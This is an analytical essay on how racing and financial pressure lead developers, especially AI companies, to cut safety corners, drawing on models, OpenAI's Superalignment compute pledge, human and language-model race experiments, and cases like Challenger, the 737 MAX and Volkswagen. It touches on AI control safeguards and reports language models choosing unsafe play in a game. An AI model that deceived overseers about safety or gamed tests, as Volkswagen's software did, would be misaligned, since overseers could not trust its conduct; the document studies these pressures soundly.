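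Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Jensen and colleagues define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is expensive. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and one developer is much more cautious than its rival, subsidising the cautious one is better than giving the same subsidy to the rival. If it is only somewhat more cautious, subsidising it often makes a disaster more likely. If losing developers can also cause disasters, the cautious developer may not be the better one to subsidise, even when the difference in caution is large.

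They also try defining a cautious developer as one that would suffer more from a disaster. Subsidising the bolder developer is then often the better choice. When the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for the added danger. When the bolder developer gets it, it faces less pressure, and its cautious rival gives up less safety in response. The result depends on the numbers chosen and applies only to developers that want to win, not to any that care only about safety.

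An investor who backs a developer because it is slightly more responsible than its competitors should therefore consider how those competitors will react, not just whether the developer has good intentions.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous on arrival depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size at which reaching AGI stops being worthwhile on average. According to UChicago News, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. AGI would still arrive sooner, leaving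 society less time to prepare.

### A careful developer in a hurry

Time can be scarcer than chips, and a shortage of it affects even well-intentioned developers. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, describes a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer has exactly the same values and beliefs as its critic, but circumstances force it to keep building and using AI. For example, it may have a competitor a year behind and believe that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous.

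Such a developer can give up only so much usefulness for safety, and it spends this safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. Suppose it can afford four weeks of delay. One safeguard would lower the chance of a disaster by four percentage points and take a week. Another would lower it by three points and take three weeks, and a last one would lower it by two points and take four weeks. The developer adopts the first two and leaves out the last, although it knows that the last would work. (These numbers are invented.)

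Outsiders can help either by reducing the compute, money and time that safeguards require or by increasing the budget. If someone found a way to install the last safeguard in an afternoon, the developer would gladly use it. Redwood Research adds that faster capability research can also increase the budget. If each further gain in speed is worth less than the one before, a more powerful developer loses less by giving up some speed. This effect is weakened because advances spread to competitors through new products, job changes, conversation and hacking. If θ is high, the more powerful developer also has a harder safety problem to solve with its larger budget.

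Whether the rushed developer is cutting a corner depends on the standard used. It does less on safety than it would without rivals, but it makes the best choice it can see in its situation. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a careless developer that uses its rivals as an excuse. They can check whether it adopts the safeguards that take almost no time or money, since a shortage of time cannot explain leaving those out.

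The model does not fit a developer that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff. Such a developer will choose the measures that please them, which may do little to reduce the danger. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur.

### How large the safety tax is

Scarcity would hardly matter if making AI safe cost almost nothing. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) estimated that the safety rules then under discussion in the United States would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a frontier model. The rules would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for abilities such as hacking critical infrastructure, report dangerous results and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

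Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a company doing similar work at higher salaries would spend $25 million. He expected training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and technology to verify where chips are, which were the demands he expected next.

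The estimate depends on the price of training. If a model cost $2.5 billion to train, the same tests would be ten times as large a share. The estimate also covers only a short list of rules, leaving out, for example, research on how to align future systems and the income a developer loses by holding back a finished model. In 2023, OpenAI thought one safety problem alone deserved a fifth of the computing power it had secured.

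Rohit Krishnan objects that nobody can separate safety work so neatly from the rest of a company. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), he argues that every added check forces people to coordinate, which slows the whole organisation, and that more compliance work may put off talented recruits. He compares safety work to Facebook's legal department, which by his count has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. The department is 2.5 percent of the staff, but he believes it holds the business back by far more than that.

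Krishnan does not measure how much the lawyers slow Facebook down, and he accepts that the company presumably finds them worth it. Alexander's figure already includes a tenfold allowance for complexity, staff and delay, so Krishnan's objection holds only if that allowance is far too small. The allowance could be too small, because it comes from informal conversations rather than any company's accounts.

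A percentage of training cost is a poor measure of how much a delay matters. A test that costs $25 million and holds up a launch for a month may matter little to a developer with a long lead but a great deal to one that fears losing the prize, like the racing companies in Gan's model. So both bloggers may be right about different developers, or about the same developer at different times.

### Paying only where the danger is

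Some safeguards, such as having several other models check a model's work, are expensive every time they are used. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes using them only for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If a safeguard makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1 percent of actions, the total cost rises by about 10 percent. A competitor that skipped the safeguard would avoid only that increase.

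Developers would have to know which actions are dangerous. Some cases are fairly obvious, such as letting an AI help train its successor. Companies can also arrange their work so that few actions are dangerous, as they do when they let only a few trusted employees make payments from the company's bank account.

The saving disappears quickly if more actions are dangerous. If 1 percent were, the same safeguard would double the total cost. The post says some risks may be spread too widely to isolate, though its author does not expect this. The method also does little to help a developer short of time before a launch, because it lowers the cost of running a model safely but not the cost of finding out whether the model is safe.

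Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, suggests treating the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability, so today's costs may not last. The tax could be a large one-off investment to solve a problem, or a share of resources that developers have to keep spending. A developer that can manage the one-off investment might still struggle with the continual spending, because it would be tempted to cut back with every new model.

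### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-documented promise of resources for AI safety. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company wrote that it had no solution to this problem and that failure could threaten humanity's existence. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

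The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and nothing it acquired later. If its supply then grew tenfold, it could keep the promise with about 2 percent of the new total. The timing was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the final year.

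About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn, reporting for *Fortune*, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got its chips from OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between these reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the lack of chips prevented more ambitious work.

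OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other work. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* put the team's share of computing power at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That share might have been compatible with a promise to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team long before then.

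In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that its commitment had always applied to safety work across the company rather than to a single team, and that it was still honouring the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this. It called the new team OpenAI's main research bet but said many other teams would contribute. However, it promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than AI safety in general. For example, work to stop a current chatbot from giving harmful answers would count under the letter's description but hardly under the announcement's.

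Read literally, the promise gives OpenAI until July 2027 to use the computing power. Outsiders can't check whether it will without knowing how much OpenAI had secured in 2023 and which projects it counts. The stronger evidence that OpenAI cut corners is that it described the problem as unsolved and potentially fatal to humanity and then, according to Kahn's sources, repeatedly refused chips to the team it had created to solve it.

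Scarcity was probably not the only cause. Five of the sources said the team's difficulties worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about what research was useful, since Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said after Leike left that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development. More chips would not have removed either of these causes, and the team would still have had to compete for its share every quarter.

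## Experiments with simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people into an artificial race, set the rewards and dangers, and recorded every choice.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers online and paired them as representatives of rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

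The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Every Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their chance of one was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a cap of 60 percent, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

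The table gives the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.19 | £0.11 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £0.97 | £0.11 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £0.24 | £0.11 |

With a cap of 10 percent, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe, so racing is reasonable. With the higher caps, two Unsafe players do much worse than two Safe ones. If these were the only two ways to play, each player at those caps would do best by making the same choice as the other, as in Grace's game at 50 percent risk.

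Mixing Safe and Unsafe choices can pay better still. Suppose the cap is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and so earns about £1.99 on average. In Polborn's terms, a tiny advantage is completely decisive in this contest.

### How much the danger mattered

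Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded their predictions that people would choose Safe more often with a cap of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. They measured this attitude by asking each person to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points.

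The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would race.

The researchers then added the group with a 10 percent cap, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of the new group, 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent cap and 43 percent of the group with the 90 percent cap. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

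The optimistic claim implies that people will take more care when the danger is greater, but in this experiment a ninefold increase in the maximum danger reduced Unsafe choices by at most eight percentage points. This is evidence against the claim, although people playing for £2 may not have made the effort to work out how the maximum affected them. People who liked gambling were no more likely to choose Unsafe, which is equally strong evidence against the view that a few reckless people cause races.

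### Copying and catching up

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The clearest was that participants responded to their rivals' moves. In the main regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6) for a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival. If that participant would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, they would do so about 65 percent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

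Position in the race seemed to matter too. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as a fear of falling behind.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients show the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that assumes position affects everyone alike, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

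Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, also calculate from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This follows from the rules. Both players play the same number of rounds and every Unsafe choice is worth an extra half step, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often always wins. The gap is therefore not evidence of anyone's motives, and it doesn't contradict the catching-up explanation. The same rules make the effect of position hard to study, because the players in front have already taken more risks and may simply be bolder.

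All these patterns are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. A search through enough possible patterns will find a few that arose by chance, and the usual significance tests don't account for this. The estimated reaction to rivals also depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a different analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies a player's odds of playing Unsafe by only about 1.3, and the effect narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences in how often pairs play Unsafe overall.

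Copying is still the more believable of the two findings, because people in many other repeated-game experiments also tend to copy an opponent's last move. Participants copied safe choices as well as unsafe ones. They were more likely to choose Safe when their rival had just done so, which is mildly encouraging for a developer that hopes to set an example.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a study in which seven language models played the same game: two small models from OpenAI, three fast and cheap ones from Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the basic version, each model raced against a copy of itself 30 times.

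Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent. Google's models chose it most often, at 73 to 83 percent. They also reacted differently to the danger. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices over the whole race for the people and five of the models (the human figures leave out the first round).

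| Player | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to what the optimists would predict. It almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low, where racing gives both sides a slightly higher reward, and almost never when the risk was high. GPT-5-nano was careful whatever the cap. All the players faced the same rewards and form of competition, so the structure of the race did not by itself determine how careful they were.

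People differed from one another far more than copies of a single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven recurring patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5-nano would do.

The models also responded strongly to instructions. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A manager who left such decisions to a language model might therefore get roughly the level of caution they asked for.

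It is uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a comprehension test for another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well be better at this, but a sensible-looking series of moves does not prove that they are.

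Races with more players did not settle the disagreement between Polborn and Gan about the effect of the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The rewards also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

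### Long shots and bold gambles

Economists' research on risk-taking in tournaments long predates concerns about an AI race. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of this work, participants often take more risks when doing so can improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, and when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect also varies with the rules of the contest, the participants' sex and whether they won or lost earlier rounds.

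The finding about unlikely winners seems to conflict with Dafoe's view that competition puts little pressure on a contestant who is far behind. Both can be true if Dafoe means pressure to work harder. A wild gamble might still succeed where a little more effort would not, and a likely loser has little to lose by trying it. Developers can leave out safety work either to gain a little speed or as a gamble. Skipping a month of testing to launch a month earlier brings a small, predictable gain. A developer that lets a poorly understood AI system run its research may be hoping for a sudden large advance, which could tempt one that has nearly lost.

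In the online race, choosing Unsafe brings only a small, predictable gain. A player who is two steps behind a rival that always chooses Safe needs four Unsafe moves in a row to catch up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about desperate gambles.

### What players tell governments

Players of *Intelligence Rising* can pretend to be careful, unlike players in the online race, who each see whether the other has just chosen Safe or Unsafe. *Intelligence Rising* is a board game with cards and dice that takes four to five hours. Usually four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* that they had tested the game at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants.

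*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Its main finding about companies, quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), is that they generally end up racing and that they stress safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. In the games, governments that think they are losing sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

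A company that promises a government safety and then neglects it is clearly cutting corners. Unlike the online race and the mathematical models, the role-play allows for this behaviour. But the role-play is weaker evidence than a record of individual choices, because it depends on what facilitators noticed and thought worth reporting. Players in a game about an AI race may also feel that they are supposed to race.

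Races were common in these games, but the outcomes varied a good deal. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the intensity of the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States, and that safety can still get priority when it is treated as part of national security.

### From volunteers to companies

Every participant in the online experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have behaved alone. Giving some participants no rival would have provided that comparison. Giving others, chosen at random, a head start would have tested the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues that leaders take less care as their lead shrinks.

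The stakes were also tiny. A participant who suffered a setback lost a couple of pounds and still received a fixed £2 for taking part. People might think harder and take fewer risks if they could lose something that mattered to them. But a company that could lose billions in a disaster may also expect to gain billions by winning, so larger stakes would not obviously make it more cautious.

The kind of risk probably matters more. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied, so a player who stayed behind was safe however reckless the winner had been. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm gains no safety by staying out. The experiment also excludes externalities. For both reasons, it probably understates the pressure to cut corners.

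It may also overstate that pressure because nobody outside the game could come to harm. Participants therefore had no moral reason to choose Safe, whereas an engineer who believes that a product might kill people has a strong moral reason to be careful.

Finally, each participant decided alone, with two minutes for each move. Like the mathematical models, the experiment leaves out the engineers, managers and board members who might stop a reckless launch or conceal its dangers, and the regulators who might object afterwards. When many people share a decision, each may also assume that somebody else has checked the danger.

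## Evidence from other hazardous industries and from science

Every player in the online experiment had rivals, but some real industries come close to allowing a comparison between organisations with and without rivals. In New York State, licensed private garages test cars' emissions. Most compete for drivers' business, while a few hundred belong to city governments, universities or utilities and test only their owners' vehicles. Both groups can carry out the test properly, so a difference between them probably has little to do with competence.

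### Car inspections with and without rivals

The state fixes the price of a test, so garages compete on service, and most drivers want to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. They then analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Garages' pass rates averaged 93 percent and rose by about 0.09 percentage points with each extra competitor within 0.2 miles. That is equivalent to passing roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail. Garages may cluster in places that differ in other ways, but those that tested only their owners' vehicles were no more lenient when other garages were nearby.

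This effect is very small. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that this is because New York's garages already faced plenty of competition. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to follow the same vehicles and companies before and after a competitor arrived. The existing company's pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Its pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so it rejected only half as many polluting cars. The increase began at least six months before the competitor opened, and it was largest where the existing company had been the only one. Further competitors made little difference. The researchers also found almost no effect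 when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies already compete.

The government mostly added companies where the number of cars was growing, so the areas that gained a competitor were not chosen at random. Following individual vehicles removes much of this problem.

Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in the areas that gained a competitor. Traffic accidents did not measurably change, although companies also passed more cars on the safety inspection. One possible reason is that drivers who learn of a bad brake during the inspection repair it even if the car passes. They have much less reason to repair an exhaust that harms other people. If so, competition would most harm the kind of safety Dafoe had in mind, which earns nothing in the market.

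In Barahona and colleagues' model of an area with two companies, either both inspect honestly or both cheat. Both should prefer honesty, since they split the same drivers either way and could lose their licence by cheating. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in a similar position when racing and pacing are both equilibria. The Chilean companies ended up in the worse equilibrium as soon as there were two of them. AI developers might do better because they are few, prominent and able to talk to one another, but in Chile a shared interest in restraint did not lead to restraint.

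### Hurried science

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. It records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as the finest detail that the experimental data can resolve. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite its structure. Proteins near the top of this ranking were 60 percent more likely than those near the bottom to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists also finished the top-ranked proteins' structures more than two months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

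Important proteins may simply be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that work to fill gaps in the database and care less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the decline. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists in several fields believed a project faced. Scientists who expected more competition reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. The survey is better evidence about cause than the database, although scientists may not act in the laboratory as they report in a survey.

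The reward for coming first was fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. So skilled people can hurry even when a race is not winner-take-all.

Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Hurrying does much more damage when nobody can repeat the work after a failure.

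### Poor years, debts and profit targets

Other studies measure financial pressure rather than rivalry. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating profit the year before. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the profit margin, a typical amount of variation, went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an average airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

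When Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the period, the estimated effect became larger and more precise. The same airline had more accidents after less profitable years than after more profitable ones, which is hard to explain by some airlines having consistently better managers who are good at both profit and safety. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest could raise money more easily or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, watched them more closely. Accidents are too rare for her accident data to firmly establish this difference between large and small airlines. Data on less serious incidents can, but they depend on what airlines choose to report.

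*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied injuries at individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. The paper also examined three events that changed the cash available to some companies but not others: a tax holiday on foreign profits in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it, especially if they were heavily in debt. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8 to 12 percent.

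None of these events was a true experiment. The link between cash flow and injuries also disappears in the ordinary yearly data when Cohn and Wardlaw compare each workplace only with itself in other years. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

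A company's market value was 6.1 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. If injuries cause this loss, companies short of cash neglect safety even when doing so later costs their shareholders money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also finds that workers face more danger after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain power over it.

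Profitable companies can also feel pressure if investors expect a particular result. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. Injury rates were higher where workloads were heavier and where companies cut spending that may have included training and supervision. Companies that just reach a target may differ from others in ways that Caskey and Ozel could not measure.

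Caskey and Ozel's summary of their work, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), reports that the link between earnings expectations and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and where a company relied on government contracts that a poor safety record could endanger. Attention from analysts may also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers discuss safety more often with investors. Analysts can therefore harm safety through the profit targets they set and improve it through their scrutiny.

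A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates Rose's result. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that the airlines were safest when they did either much better or much worse than their recent performance. Rose's statistical model assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could not have revealed this pattern. If the later finding is right, the danger is greatest when a small saving could decide whether managers reach their goal. This resembles Dafoe's view that pressure peaks in a close contest.

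### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The Challenger disaster left an unusually full record of what people inside an organisation were thinking as it became less careful, which statistics cannot show. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

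According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had classed the booster seals since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After finding damage to a second seal in July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

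On the evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees. Thiokol's Allan McDonald later told the accident commission that NASA did not accept this advice and asked for more data showing that the cold itself made the problem with the booster seals worse. NASA's own procedure required Thiokol to certify in writing that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous.

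The engineers could not prove that cold had damaged the seals, partly because one seal had also leaked on a warm day. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion and reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. One manager was told to take off his "engineering hat". There was also a failure of competence, because the engineers had not shown the flights with undamaged seals, and the full record pointed much more clearly to the cold.

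The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the disaster was caused by mistake rather than misconduct. She had begun her research suspecting that managers broke rules to keep to a schedule, as many readers of the commission's report believed. She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations turned out to be fully consistent with NASA's rules.

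Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety rule comes to seem acceptable because nothing has gone wrong yet. After a flight damaged a seal, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable and recommended flying again. They judged the next damage against what they had last accepted, although the original design allowed for none. Each step was small, and each safe return made it seem justified. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that kept it to themselves. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam struck its wing during launch, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* presents that loss as a sign that Vaughan's work was far-sighted.

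If Vaughan is right, an organisation can become reckless while still taking every precaution it thinks the risk requires, because its view of the risk can change. Its conduct is then better judged against its early written promises than against its current judgement. NASA's procedures allowed its waivers, but the waivers were visible departures from a constraint that NASA itself had imposed.

### Drift and deliberate cheating

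The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of movement more generally in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation as working within three limits. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to keep their workload acceptable. Both tend to push the organisation toward accidents.

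People notice costs and workload every day, but they may discover the limit of safety only by crossing it. Backup protections can make this worse, because neglecting one has no visible effect while the others hold. An organisation can therefore drift into unsafe practice without anyone deciding to be unsafe. Rasmussen's model explains accidents better than it predicts them, because it does not specify how fast an organisation will drift, and training, inspections or a strong safety department can counteract the drift.

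Boeing was under similar pressure when it launched the 737 MAX in 2011 in response to Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. It added software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. The majority staff of the US House transport committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that cost, schedule and competition had shaped many of Boeing's decisions. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training, and had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million a plane if its pilots needed that training.

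Boeing had evidence of the danger. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed airline pilots would react within about four seconds, and left the software out of their manuals. After the first crash in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the planes keep flying until a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

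Disaster investigators look for pressure and usually find it, but they rarely check how much pressure successful projects were under. Boeing's case is therefore good evidence that a highly skilled company can cut corners, but not of how often such companies do.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests deliberately rather than drifting into it. The company sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. If Anyone Builds It dates these sales from 2008 to 2015. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that its staff had realised they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new American limits and attracted enough buyers. The engineers were skilled enough to design a sophisticated fraud, but they could not build such an engine, or would not at an acceptable price.

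Less competition would not necessarily have helped, because companies that can coordinate may agree to do less for safety. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had agreed to limit the size of the tanks holding a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, because larger tanks took up luggage space that customers valued.

### Organisations that stayed safe

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Their examples were American air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. The organisations trained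 constantly, kept spare staff and equipment, and encouraged people to report their own mistakes.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safety devices can make such a system harder to understand. On this view, a disaster can happen even if nobody cut corners, and a good safety record may be partly due to luck.

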